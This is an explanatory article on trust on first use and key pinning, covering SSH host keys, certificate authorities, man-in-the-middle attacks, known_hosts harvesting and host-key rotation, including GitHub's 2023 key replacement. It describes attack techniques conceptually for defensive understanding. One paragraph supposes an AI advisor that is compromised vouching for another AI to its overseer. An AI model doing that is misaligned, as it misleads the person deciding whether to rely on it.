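# Trust on first use and key pinning: checking the other party directly instead of relying on intermediaries

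## How software decides whose key it has

Encryption protects a message only if the sender has used the right person's key, so software needs a way to check whose key it has. Trust on first use (TOFU) and key pinning do this without relying on an intermediary to vouch for the other party. Under TOFU, a program accepts the key it sees at first contact, stores it, and expects the same key afterwards. Under key pinning, a program stores a rule, called a pin, that limits which keys it will accept for a given party. Secure Shell (SSH), the protocol administrators use to log in to distant computers, commonly works by TOFU. The messaging app Signal lets two users compare keys by hand, and web browsers for some years let sites pin their keys. Most other secure traffic, including ordinary web browsing, depends on intermediaries.

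### Public and private keys

With older ciphers, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to share a key without anyone else seeing it. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement. Each person generates two mathematically linked keys, a public key to give to anyone who wants it and a private key to keep secret. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, a post for Signal's users, Yen (2026) compares the public key to the address of a locked mailbox, where anyone can drop in a letter, and the private key to the key that opens the mailbox, which only the owner has.

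In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie dates the discovery to the spring of 1975 and describes its benefit as separating the ability to encrypt from the ability to decrypt. Many people can encrypt messages that only one person can read. One person can also produce a digital signature, a message that many people can read but nobody else could have produced.

The RSA method, named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, shows both uses in a few lines of arithmetic. Kohnfelder (1978) describes it in *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT. The user picks two primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. She then picks two exponents, e and d, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The pair (n, e) is her public key, and d is her private key. To encrypt a number M, a sender computes C = Mᵉ mod n, the remainder when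 Mᵉ is divided by n. The user recovers M by computing Cᵈ mod n.

If p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. The exponents e = 3 and d = 7 work because their product, 21, is one more than 20. The message 4 is encrypted as 4³ mod 33 = 31 and decrypted as 31⁷ mod 33 = 4. To sign the number 4, the owner computes 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and anyone can confirm that 16³ mod 33 = 4. Anyone who can factor n can compute the private exponent d, which is easy with numbers this small, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

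Public keys are too long to compare easily by eye, so programs run them through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the key's fingerprint. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second key with the same fingerprint. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) specifies 44-character fingerprints for web keys, short enough to store by the thousand. Two people can also read a fingerprint to each other over the telephone, as *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) suggests for SSH servers.

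### How a false key defeats encryption

A public key needs no secrecy, so it can travel over an open channel. The recipient still has to know whose it is. As Kohnfelder points out, two strangers cannot settle this by asking each other for their keys, because an impostor can answer with a key of his own. The attack that follows is the man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker gives each side his own key and relays the traffic. Ylonen and Lonvick describe the SSH version, which runs as follows:

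1. The attacker places a device on the network path between the user's program and the server before the session begins.
2. The program asks to connect, and the device replies with the attacker's public key. The server's real key would be no use here, since the attacker lacks the private key that goes with it and could neither decrypt nor sign.
3. The device opens a second session with the real server and poses as the user.
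4. From then on the device decrypts whatever arrives on one side, reads or alters it, encrypts it again and sends it out on the other.

Both ends see a working encrypted connection. An attacker who only listens cannot read this traffic, even if nobody has checked a key. To read it, he has to put himself between the parties and substitute his own key.

In messaging, an attacker can substitute a key in the directory that distributes them. The Signal app sends each user's public key to Signal, which gives it to anyone who wants to write to that user. In Yen's example, Bob looks up Alice's key but receives Mallory's, because Mallory has taken control of the directory. She decrypts Bob's invitation to coffee, changes the time, encrypts the message with Alice's real key and sends it on. Alice sees no sign of the change, and the attack requires no weakness in the encryption. Yen considers such an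 attack on Signal very unlikely, since it would take an insider or a break-in at a major cloud provider.

### Letting someone else vouch

One answer is to have a third party vouch for the key. This relies on transitive trust, which means accepting C because B, whom you trust, vouches for C. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography, proposed a central directory called the Public File. Each user would register once, in person, by providing a name and public key, and would receive the directory's public key. Users would then ask the directory for a key whenever they wanted to write to someone new.

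Kohnfelder thought it a nuisance to keep asking the Public File for keys, so he invented the certificate. A certificate holds a name, a public key and a value that only the Public File can compute, which is in effect its signature on the name and key. Anyone who has the Public File's own public key can verify that value, so a user can send her certificate to a stranger without either of them contacting the Public File again.

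A certificate authority (CA), the modern successor to the Public File, is an organisation that signs statements binding a name to a public key. On the web, a root authority signs certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign certificates for websites. The browser verifies each signature in the chain until it reaches a root on its built-in list. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) puts the number of root authorities in the hundreds and calls each one a single point of failure.

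Few users have ever looked at that list. Under the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Google decides which roots Chrome trusts by default, based on public records and continuing reviews, and may remove an authority that breaks the rules. From September 2027, Google will normally accept at most two root certificates from any one owner. A person who visits a bank's site in Chrome therefore trusts Google's judgment of a root authority, that authority's judgment of an intermediate, and the intermediate's check on the bank.

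Transitive trust needs careful authorities, and the user's software must also get the authorities' own keys directly from a safe source. In practice, these keys come with the browser or operating system. Transitive trust therefore reduces the number of safe first contacts to a handful but does not eliminate them.

Relying on an authority fails when it vouches for the wrong key, whether through carelessness, malice or a break-in. Kohnfelder noted in 1978 that an enemy who broke the Public File's key could impersonate anybody in the system, and he asked who could reliably run such a file for all the world's diplomatic traffic. Having hundreds of authorities makes matters worse in one respect, because any of them can ordinarily issue a certificate for any site, including sites that have never dealt with it.

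Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare, an internet company, uses that address for a public service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Its genuine certificate came from a different authority, DigiCert. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. To impersonate the service with one of these certificates, an attacker would also have needed the matching private key and a position on the victim's network path.

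He would also have needed a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's list included it by default, but the lists of Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not. The incident could therefore have endangered only people whose software listed Fina, which is narrower than Cloudflare's conclusion that a single rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk. That could still be a great many people, hardly any of whom chose the list.

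### Relying on one's own contact

The alternative is direct trust, which means accepting a party because you have dealt with it or checked it yourself. This removes the risk that an authority will vouch falsely, but it requires either a first contact free of attackers or a separate channel for comparing keys. Direct trust comes in three forms, which fail in different ways.

With **trust on first use**, software remembers the key it receives on the first connection and checks later keys against it. This requires nothing of the user at the start and protects her against any attacker who later presents a different key. *Perspectives*, by Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, identifies two weaknesses. An attacker who is already on the network path at the first connection can get his own key stored as the genuine one. And when a later key doesn't match, the user has to work out for herself whether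 the cause is an attack or a routine replacement. The first weakness is slightly less serious than it sounds, because the attacker must stay on the path for every later connection. If he misses one, the software receives the genuine key and the mismatch exposes him.

**Comparing keys by hand.** The two parties compare fingerprints over a separate channel, such as a meeting or a phone call. This is called an out-of-band check, and it can catch an attacker who has been there from the start. If an attacker, Mallory, has substituted her own key for Alice's, the fingerprint Alice reads out won't match the one on Bob's phone. The attacker must not control the separate channel, so sending the fingerprint through the suspect connection is worthless. Ylonen and Lonvick suggest that server administrators publish fingerprints on paper or on secured web pages. A web page is convenient, but its security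 normally depends on a certificate authority, so the check again relies on an intermediary.

**Accepting only keys on a stored list.** A program can come with a list of pinned keys, so it doesn't have to trust an unverified key at first contact. The user then depends on whoever compiled the list and delivered the program. If the legitimate party switches to a key that is not on the list, the program refuses the connection, a failure known as lockout.

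These forms can overlap, and they can also be added to certificate authorities. Web pinning did both. In the scheme that Evans and colleagues specify, the browser first validates a site's certificate chain as usual, then applies an "additional correctness check", which requires at least one key in the chain to match a stored pin. A site could pin its authority's key instead of its own. Someone who broke into any other authority then could not impersonate the site to returning visitors. Break-ins of that kind in 2011 motivated the scheme. The browser usually learned the pins on its first visit, so pinning could not protect that visit. An interceptor still needed a certificate that passed the ordinary validation, a check that SSH with a remembered key lacks.

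### What the checks cost

Direct checks avoid the danger of a false introduction, but people do not use them for everything, mainly because large groups need too many of them. In a group of N people who all verify one another, each person has N − 1 others to check, and each check serves two people, so the group needs (N² − N)/2 comparisons. Kohnfelder used the same formula to count the secret keys that a group would need under the older ciphers. A group of 1,000 people needs 499,500 comparisons, while a central authority needs 1,000 enrolments for the same group.

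If a comparison and an enrolment each take five minutes, every one of the group's 1,000 members would spend about 83 hours comparing keys, roughly as long as the authority would spend enrolling the whole group. Adding another person would take 1,000 more comparisons without the authority, or one enrolment with it. If a member replaced her key, she would have to repeat 999 comparisons, or the authority would have to issue one new certificate.

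This total is the worst case, since hardly anyone needs to verify a thousand people. If each member checked only 20 contacts, it would fall to 10,000. Remembering the first key requires no comparisons until something changes, which largely explains its popularity. Wendlandt and colleagues attribute the rise of the SSH approach to the high cost of setting up and running an authority for ordinary servers. The count also understates the difficulty of relying on a central authority, because a certificate is hard to take back. If someone steals a private key, the old certificate stays in circulation, and Kohnfelder could offer only partial remedies: lists of certificates to ignore, expiry dates, or checking with the authority.

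An overseer of AI, meaning the person or body responsible for deciding whether to rely on an AI system, faces the same choice about a new AI advisor, a system whose judgment she would consult about decisions or about other AI systems. She may accept it because an advisor she already uses vouches for it. That is quick, but if the existing advisor is mistaken or compromised, she may end up with two bad advisors and take their agreement as confirmation. Or she may check the new one herself. The number of checks grows more slowly for her than for the group of 1,000, because only she has to be satisfied. Ten advisors require ten checks, while ten people verifying one another would need 45. Each check is likely to be much harder, though. Two fingerprints either match or they do not, and a match establishes only which system she is dealing with. She also has to decide what she can check about the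 quality of its advice.

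## SSH: storing a server's key at the first connection

SSH brought trust on first use into everyday work long before the method had a name. The protocol is still widely used. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) cites a count of nearly 21 million SSH services on the internet in May 2022. An SSH server normally has a host key, a key pair it uses to prove that it is the same server as before. Most users' programs learn the public half from the server itself the first time they connect.

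### One connection, step by step

Suppose Alice's laptop connects to a server named build.example.org. The procedure in *SSH Transport Layer Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) combines a signature with Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over an open channel. Both sides start with the same large prime p and base g.

1. The laptop picks a random number x and sends e = gˣ mod p.
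2. The server picks a random number y and computes f = gʸ mod p and the shared secret K = eʸ mod p.
3. The server hashes the two sides' opening messages together with its public host key, e, f and K. It signs the result, H, with its private host key and sends the laptop the public host key, f and the signature.
4. The laptop checks whether this is the right host key for build.example.org.
5. The laptop computes K as fˣ mod p, which gives the same number the server got. It then recomputes H and verifies the signature.

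An eavesdropper sees e and f but cannot feasibly compute K. The signature proves that the sender of the host key holds the matching private key and took part in this session, because H depends on fresh random numbers from both sides. A signature replayed from an earlier session would therefore fail at step 5.

The signature does not prove whose key it is, since an attacker can sign with his own key. Protection against a man-in-the-middle attack therefore depends on step 4, for which the protocol does not prescribe a method. The client may rely on a certificate, look the key up in a local database, or accept it without verification.

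OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, uses a local database by default, a text file called `known_hosts` in the user's home directory. Each line pairs a server's name with a public key. An administrator can also install a file of keys for everyone on a machine, so those users don't have to trust an unverified key when they first connect to a server listed in the file.

The lookup can end in three ways. If the file lists the name with the same key, the connection goes ahead and Alice notices nothing. If the file has no entry for the name, the client has nothing to compare the key with, so it asks her whether to connect. If the file lists the name with a different key, OpenSSH prints a large key-change warning and by default closes the connection.

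When the key is unknown, the prompt opens with a line such as "The authenticity of host 'server (192.168.10.24)' can't be established." It then gives the key's fingerprint and lists any other names under which the same key is already stored. It ends with the question "Are you sure you want to continue connecting (yes/no/[fingerprint])?"

If Alice types "yes", the client stores the key permanently. If she has obtained the fingerprint from the server's administrator, she can paste it instead of typing "yes", and the client will compare it with the fingerprint of the server's key. This lets her check the key out of band at the first connection with almost no extra effort.

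A setting called `StrictHostKeyChecking` controls what happens when the key is unknown or has changed. The OpenSSH manual, as distributed by Arch Linux, gives these effects:

| Setting | Unknown key | Changed key |
|---|---|---|
| `yes` | Refuses; the user must add the key by hand | Refuses |
| `ask` (the default) | Asks, and stores the key if the user agrees | Refuses |
| `accept-new` | Stores the key without asking | Refuses |
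| `no` or `off` | Stores the key without asking | Connects, with restrictions |

Only `ask` and `accept-new` are trust on first use. Under `yes` the user needs the key in advance, and under `no` the client stores keys but still connects if a key has changed. The restrictions in the last row include disabling password login, to keep an interceptor from collecting the password.

The `accept-new` setting came later than the others. In *[Bug 2400] StrictHostKeyChecking=no behaviour on HOST_CHANGED is excessively insecure*, the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller proposed it as a way to skip the prompt for new servers but still disconnect when a key changes. He suggested that `no` might one day mean the same as `accept-new`, but the manual still groups `no` with `off`.

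People want settings that skip the host-key prompt mainly because an automated job cannot answer it. PuTTY, another SSH client, has no option to accept every host key because its developers have refused to add one. *accept-host-keys*, their note on the request, argues that host keys are the only guarantee against an active attacker and advises users to store the right key before the job runs. This is a good reason to reject `off`, but a weaker reason to reject `accept-new`, which still catches a later change of key. A person who types "yes" without looking at the fingerprint gets no more protection than `accept-new` gives.

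### Why SSH was built this way

In the first version of the protocol, described in Ylonen's November 1995 draft *SSH (Secure Shell) Remote Login Protocol*, the server already began by sending its host key. *SSH* (Ylonen, 1996) presented the program as a replacement for telnet, rlogin and several similar tools. Telnet sends everything unencrypted, including passwords, and rlogin could be set up to trust a machine based on its network address, which an attacker can forge. By March 1996, thousands of sites in at least 50 countries were using SSH.

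Certificates were hardly an option for SSH in 1995. Ylonen (2019) recalls in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* that no central key infrastructure for ordinary servers existed then, and adds that even now one really exists only for web servers. If SSH had required certificates, administrators would have needed to set up an authority before anyone could log in. With host keys, one administrator could install the program on one server and colleagues could start using it.

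In RFC 4251, which describes SSH's architecture, Ylonen and Lonvick report the working group's view that ease of use is critical to whether people adopt a security tool, and that a tool improves security only if people use it. The group therefore believed that letting users skip the check of the server's key at the first connection would make the internet as a whole more secure, even though it makes the individual connection less secure.

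The same document recommends that programs normally not allow unchecked connections by default, and it describes use without a reliable link between server and key as "inherently insecure". It still permits an unchecked first connection, as a stopgap until a widespread key infrastructure emerges.

The argument is hard to fault as a comparison with telnet, since a user who switched to SSH and accepted an unverified key gave up nothing. But it does not show that skipping the check is wise for someone who could easily make it, and ordinary servers still lack the infrastructure that was supposed to end the transition. By 2019, Ylonen himself judged that trust on first use works well in small, static environments with technically skilled users but offers little security in large, changing ones.

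The name "trust on first use" came more than a decade after the practice. In an early formal use of the term in 2008, Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig defined "Trust-on-first-use" authentication as accepting the initial key without verification, on the assumption that no adversary is present. They noted that people also called it "leap-of-faith" authentication. By this definition, a user who checks the first fingerprint by telephone is not relying on trust on first use, although her client stores the key in the same way.

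Wendlandt and colleagues also described the method as a fixed trade-off between security and availability. A client with no stored key favours availability and accepts whatever key it receives. If the key conflicts with a stored one, the client has to favour security and refuse the connection, or ask the user.

### What a stored key guarantees

If a later connection passes the check against the stored key, the party at the other end holds the same private key as the party at first contact. The check doesn't establish that the first party was the server Alice meant to reach, so what she gains depends on whether an attacker was present at that first connection.

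If no attacker was present at the first connection, the laptop detects a later interceptor's key before Alice sends her password. If an attacker was present, the laptop has stored his key, and the key-change warning appears only when he fails to intercept a later connection.

The genuine server triggers that warning after the attacker has gone. But the text says that someone could be eavesdropping "right now", so Alice may well conclude that the real server is the impostor. She needs an out-of-band check to find out which key is genuine.

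The warning also comes too late to protect what she has already sent. If she logged in with a password, the attacker has it and can use it elsewhere. If she logged in with her own key pair, he cannot replay her signature to the real server, because it is tied to that one session. Ylonen and Lonvick point out that he can still pose as the server and record what she types.

### How much difference the first contact makes

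A simple model shows how much remembering the key helps. Suppose Alice connects to one server 1,000 times, and an attacker is present on each connection with probability 0.001, independently of the others.

If her client never checks keys, she avoids the attacker only if he is absent from all 1,000 connections. The probability of that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she has about a 63% chance of being exposed at least once. If her client stores the first key and she refuses any other, the attacker succeeds only if he is present at the first connection, so her risk is 0.1%.

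Some SSH clients have never checked host keys. According to GitLab's *Go SSH library vulnerable to Man-in-the-Middle attacks*, the SSH library for the Go programming language did not verify host keys by default until a later change required programmers to specify a verification method.

More generally, let p be the chance of an attacker on any one connection, n the number of connections and m the number of first contacts. The risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ without checking and 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ under trust on first use. If Alice spreads her 1,000 connections over 100 servers, she makes 100 first contacts, and her risk under trust on first use rises to about 9.5%, while the risk without checking stays at 63%. Trust on first use helps most when a user returns often to a few servers, and it does not reduce the risk for servers she contacts only once.

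On average, real users connect to far fewer than 100 servers. Schechter, Jung and colleagues, in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, found 37,765 entries in the `known_hosts` files of 2,477 accounts, or about 15 per account. With 15 first contacts, the model gives a risk of 1.5%. The number of contacts varies widely, though, and the 5% of users with the most contacts had together listed over three quarters of all the servers in the study. A user who sets up another device with an empty `known_hosts` file also takes the same risks again.

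The model rests on four assumptions, and each can fail.

Attackers tend to stay in one place, so attacks on separate connections are not independent. An attacker who controls the router in Alice's office is present on every connection she makes from there. In the extreme case, her network is permanently compromised with probability 0.001 and otherwise clean. A client that remembers keys and one that doesn't then face the same 0.1% risk, however many servers she uses, and remembering keys gains her nothing until she connects from somewhere else. The chance of an attack is lower than it would be if attacks were independent, but an attack that does happen can last for months.

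The first connection can be riskier than the average connection, because an attacker who understands the method will target it. He might, for instance, wait until a company announces a new server. He may also trick users into accepting his key as the server's, a possibility that Ylonen and Lonvick raise.

**Alice refuses changed keys.** If she accepts one without verifying it, as users commonly do, that counts as another first contact. Host keys change often in large organisations. Ylonen estimates that a company with 100,000 servers may easily reinstall 2,000 of them a day, which typically changes their host keys. An administrator who accepted ten new keys a day without checking them would reach 1,000 first contacts in 100 working days, bringing the risk back to 63%.

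Only the server should have its private key. A thief who copies it can impersonate the server without being detected, because the key still matches the one the client stored. When many machines share a key, a break-in at any of them exposes the rest. Ylonen describes a technically skilled organisation in which 30,000 machines used the same host key. He also cites an internet scan by Heninger and colleagues in which 65% of the host keys appeared on more than one machine.

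The figures of 63% and 0.1% illustrate why the number of first contacts matters, but they are not estimates of any real user's risk, partly because the 0.001 is invented.

### What an intruder learns from known_hosts

Schechter and colleagues had gathered their `known_hosts` data to study a different danger, that an intruder who breaks into a user's account can use the file to find other machines to attack. An ordinary `known_hosts` file lists the servers its owner has used, in the order she first used them, so her login is most likely to still work on the servers at the bottom.

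One attacker did this on a large scale in 2004. He broke into systems at universities, companies, national laboratories and military sites, and some of them had to go offline for days. At one site, the logs showed him connecting to the servers listed in a `known_hosts` file immediately after reading it.

To measure the danger, the researchers offered users and administrators a script to run on their own machines. The script disguised the network addresses it reported. The researchers received data from 173 hosts in 25 top-level domains, such as .edu and .de. About 60% of the listed destinations were on networks close to the machine that held the file, but about 30% were in distant parts of the address space, so an intruder could use the files to move from one institution to another.

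The researchers then traced how far an intruder could get by following entries from one machine to the next. From a typical starting point he could reach more than 100 machines at the second step and about 2,000 by the third. These numbers are for a bad case, in which he can break into any SSH server he finds, and for a particular set of networks, because the participants were volunteers.

An intruder who relies on stolen logins would get less far, but many logins were easy to steal because 276 of the 447 files holding users' private login keys had no passphrase. The accounts with these unprotected keys listed 36% of all the destinations in the study.

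Schechter and colleagues proposed storing a hash in place of each server's name, much as computers store hashes of passwords. For every entry, the client generates a random value called a salt, hashes it together with the name, and stores the salt and the hash. When Alice next types the name, the client hashes it with each stored salt and looks for a match. SSH works the same way for her as before, but an intruder who opens the file finds no readable server names.

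The researchers sent a draft to the main SSH developers on 15 February 2005, and OpenSSH 4.0, released on 9 March, included its own version of the idea. SSH Communications Security, the company Ylonen founded, also documents hashed names for the key files in its Tectia client. However, according to Ylonen, hashing makes it even harder for administrators to manage `known_hosts` files automatically.

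An intruder can still guess hashed entries by hashing likely names, such as "mail" or "gateway", with the stored salt, or by working through the numerical addresses. IPv4 allows about four billion addresses, which modern hardware can try very quickly, and the intruder can start with the 256 nearest to the machine they are on.

Schechter and colleagues therefore described a stronger scheme that hashes the server's name together with its key. To test a guess, the intruder would have to contact the server and obtain its key, which makes him easier to detect. But Alice's client could no longer distinguish a changed key from a server it had never seen, because it would find no matching entry in either case. The researchers considered this acceptable for security, since the user should check the fingerprint over a separate channel in both cases. That holds for users who do check, but someone who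 accepts first keys without checking would lose the key-change warning, her only protection. The version that OpenSSH adopted keeps this warning.

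## What happens when a stored key changes

Suppose Alice's laptop has stored a key for build.example.org, and the server later presents a different one. An administrator may have reinstalled the server, or someone may be intercepting the connection. *Host key update mechanism for SSH* (Miller, 2026) calls an unannounced change "effectively indistinguishable" from an attack when the client knows only the old key.

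A client can't tell a reinstalled server from an attacker because each can sign with its own new private key. Only a signature made with the old private key would distinguish them, and the server usually lost that key when the administrator wiped the disk. Signal users face the same ambiguity when the app reports that a contact's key has changed, since the contact may simply have reinstalled the app.

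### Accepting or refusing the new key

Wendlandt and colleagues' trade-off between security and availability is sharpest here, because Alice has to choose without knowing which case she is in:

| Source of the new key | If Alice accepts it | If Alice refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalled server | She can work as usual | She cannot log in until someone confirms the key |
| Attacker on the network path | He can read and alter the session | The attack fails |

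Ylonen warns that refusing to connect when a key changes can also break business processes, since many of them run unattended over SSH. An out-of-band check shows whether the change is legitimate or an attack, but it takes time and needs someone at the other end who knows the correct fingerprint. Wendlandt and colleagues proposed independent observers, called notaries, to supply some of this information automatically.

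By default, OpenSSH refuses to connect when a server's key has changed, but Alice can delete the old entry with one command. Her client then treats the server as new and shows the usual yes-or-no prompt. The refusal therefore protects her only if she finds out why the key changed before she deletes the entry.

### Do users check?

In *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011), Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, looked for users who did this and found none. He had originally planned to test "fuzzy fingerprints", an attack in which someone generates keys until one has a fingerprint that looks like the real one at a glance. If users compare only the first four and last four hexadecimal digits, the attacker needs about 4.3 billion (16⁸) attempts. Each attempt takes little computation, because the false key has to work but does not have to be secure.

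To get a baseline, Gutmann asked IT support staff at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many users had called or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not recall or find a record of a single case. Gutmann saw no point in continuing, since a similar-looking fingerprint could hardly prompt fewer checks than a completely different one. He concluded, ironically, that the result was good news for supporters of both SSH and certificate authorities, because neither method was worse than the other.

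This is fairly strong evidence that hardly anyone contacted support. Suppose 3,000 users encountered one changed key and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling, independently of the others. The chance of no calls would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate was therefore probably below 1 in 1,000, provided the staff would have remembered or recorded a call.

The support staff's answer is weaker evidence about checking in general. A user could have asked a colleague, looked up the fingerprint on an internal web page or compared it with the key stored on another computer without the staff knowing. Gutmann does not report how many keys changed or how many users saw a warning or gave up on the connection. The answer also does not show how users would react to an unexplained change on a server they considered especially sensitive.

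Ylonen cites Gutmann's article for the broader claim that users generally accept unknown keys without verifying them, although Gutmann had asked only about changed keys. Ylonen adds that his own experience working with dozens of large enterprises supports this claim. Both accounts rely on what practitioners remember, and neither author observed users responding to a warning.

An attacker may also be able to avoid the warning. Gutmann describes a tool, ssharp, that did this when SSH had two protocol versions with separate keys. It offered only the version the victim had not used with that server. The victim's client had no stored key for that version, so it showed the mild prompt for a new server instead of the key-change warning.

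### Two thousand warnings a day

In Ylonen's example of 100,000 servers and 2,000 reinstallations a day, the average server gets a new key every 50 days. He writes that users do not understand the resulting warnings and that even experts find verification too cumbersome to do reliably.

In a company with frequent reinstallations, a warning is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose 2,000 reinstallations a day cause one warning each, and an attacker intercepts one connection a day. Employees then see 2,001 warnings a day, and the chance that a given warning comes from an attack is 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. The client correctly detects the attacker's key, but an employee who assumes that every warning comes from a reinstallation will be right 99.95% of the time.

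If each check takes five minutes, checking all 2,001 warnings takes about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, and catches one attack. That may be worth the money if the attacker would otherwise get an administrator's password. The employee who sees a warning has less reason to check it, because she would spend five minutes of her own time to avoid a very small chance of a loss that falls mainly on her employer.

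The figure of one attack a day is invented and may well be too high. With one attack a year, the chance that a given warning is an attack falls to about 1 in 730,000. If the company instead eliminated 99% of innocent warnings, employees would see 20 of them for each daily attack, and the chance would rise to almost 5%. The company could then realistically investigate every warning.

An organisation can avoid changed-key warnings after reinstalling a machine by giving every machine the same host key. Ylonen describes an organisation where 30,000 hosts shared one key. He does not explain why, but avoiding these warnings would have been one effect. However, when machines share a key, a break-in at any one of them exposes them all.

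Ylonen's former company tried collecting each server's key centrally and copying the full list to every machine. This worked reasonably well for up to a few thousand servers. With tens of thousands of keys, the files grew to many megabytes, and the client had to search them at every login. Laptops that occasionally joined the company network were hard to keep up to date.

A company can also run an internal certificate authority to sign the key of each newly installed server. Clients then store the authority's key and accept any server with a valid certificate, so a reinstallation causes no warning. This brings back an intermediary, but one that the company runs itself. Ylonen reports that various financial institutions have used this approach successfully, though some organisations found the management tools too expensive. Most of the large enterprises he had worked with appeared to have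 no system for managing host keys. He wants future systems to check host keys automatically, without relying on users to accept them.

### GitHub's key replacement in March 2023

In March 2023, a very large number of people faced a changed key at the same time when GitHub replaced its RSA host key. GitHub hosts software projects, and many developers use SSH to download code from it and upload changes. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key*, the company discovered that week that the private half of the old key had briefly appeared in a public repository on its site. GitHub believed the exposure was accidental and had no reason to think anyone had abused the key.

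The key did not give access to GitHub's systems or to customers' data. But anyone who had copied it and could intercept a user's connection could have posed as GitHub, because the key would have matched the one stored by the user's client. GitHub replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March. Some users may have seen the new key from around 02:30, when it briefly appeared during preparations.

Users whose clients had stored the RSA key then saw a large warning headed "REMOTE HOST IDENTIFICATION HAS CHANGED!" The warning included the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" and, further down, a note that the host key might simply have changed. People who used GitHub's other two types of host key, ECDSA and Ed25519, saw no warning.

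To reconnect, users had to delete the old key, and GitHub gave them the command `ssh-keygen -R github.com` to do it. They could then paste the new key into their `known_hosts` file or run a second command that downloaded GitHub's current keys and added them. GitHub also published the new key's fingerprint so that users could check that they had added the right key.

Automated jobs could not follow these instructions. GitHub warned that some jobs on its automation service, Actions, might fail if they fetched code over SSH. It updated the component responsible, but customers who had fixed their jobs to a specific version of it had to make the change themselves. Jobs failed at other organisations too. On a mailing list for users of EPICS, a control system for scientific facilities, Torsten Bögershausen reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs. In the same exchange, Johnson (2023) wrote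 in *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* that he had also found the old key stored under about 20 numerical addresses, which GitHub's post had not covered, and had deleted those entries himself.

After GitHub replaced its leaked RSA key, a client that still had the old key stored would warn its user about the real GitHub but silently accept an impostor who held the old key. Users who ignored the warning and kept the old key, perhaps switching to another way of downloading code, remained exposed to such an impostor if they later went back to SSH.

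Users could not check through SSH itself whether the new key was right. GitHub published the key and its fingerprint on its website, and the download command fetched the keys from another GitHub web address. Both used HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, so users who followed the instructions relied on certificate authorities to vouch for GitHub's site. SSH had let them do without these intermediaries only while the key stayed the same. Following the instructions was still much safer than deleting the old entry and typing "yes" to whatever key came next. That would have repeated the risk of first contact when attackers knew that users expected a changed key.

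### How an old key can introduce a new one

OpenSSH has a way to change keys without a warning, called host-key rotation. It dates from version 6.8 in 2015, and the client setting that controls it is `UpdateHostKeys`. *How to rotate OpenSSH keys* (2023), a post written on the day of GitHub's replacement, notes that the setting is on by default. As Miller specifies it, a rotation goes as follows:

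1. The administrator generates a new host key and installs it on the server next to the old one.
2. Alice connects, her client checks the server's old key as usual, and she logs in.
3. The server sends a list of all its public host keys.
4. Her client finds a key on the list that it has not stored, and asks the server to prove that it holds the private half.
5. The server uses the new private key to sign a message that contains the new public key and an identifier for this session.
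6. The client verifies the signature and stores the new key.
7. After a grace period, the administrator removes the old key, and Alice's client already knows its replacement.

The first version had no proof of possession. *Hostkey rotation, redux* (2015) describes an attack that Philipp Kern and Jann Horn found. A malicious server, host-a, could put the public key of another server, host-b, on its list, and Alice's client would store that key under host-a's name. The next time she connected to host-a, it could pass the connection on to host-b. The key would match, and Alice would give commands to host-b while believing she was on host-a. The feature's developer disabled it and added steps 4 and 5. Because the signature covers the session identifier, host-a cannot reuse a signature that host-b made for someone else.

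The fix requires the server to have the new private key for signing, so an administrator can no longer announce a reserve key while keeping its private half offline. An attacker who breaks into the server during the grace period can therefore steal both the old and new keys.

Rotation also helps only with planned changes. A reinstalled server that has lost its old key fails at step 2, and a client that does not connect during the grace period will still show the warning. Rotation was also poorly suited to GitHub's emergency, because a grace period would have meant continuing to use the leaked key, and a client could not have been sure that a new key introduced under the leaked one came from GitHub.

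### Continuity as a chain of keys

After a rotation, Alice trusts the new key because the server used the old key to authenticate it. If the server rotates again, it uses the second key to authenticate the third. Her trust in the current key depends on every earlier one, back to the key she accepted at first contact. This is a kind of transitive trust, but each link is an earlier key of the same server rather than an outside organisation.

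Miller states that a key learned through rotation can never be more trustworthy than the key that secured the session. If an attacker supplied the first key, rotation cannot correct the mistake, and the attacker can use rotation to introduce more of his own keys. The risk also builds up with each rotation. If each one had a 1% chance of letting in a false successor, the chance that the chain was still sound after ten rotations would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

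Someone who steals a host key can use it to start a false branch. Suppose a thief has copied the private host key of build.example.org and can intercept Alice's connection once. His device passes the check at step 2, accepts her login whatever credentials she offers, and lists a new key that he generated himself. Her client stores the new key because he can prove that he holds it. If he leaves the server's genuine keys off the list, Miller's specification allows her client to delete them. If it does, her client would show the key-change warning when she connects to the real server, but would accept the thief's key without a warning.

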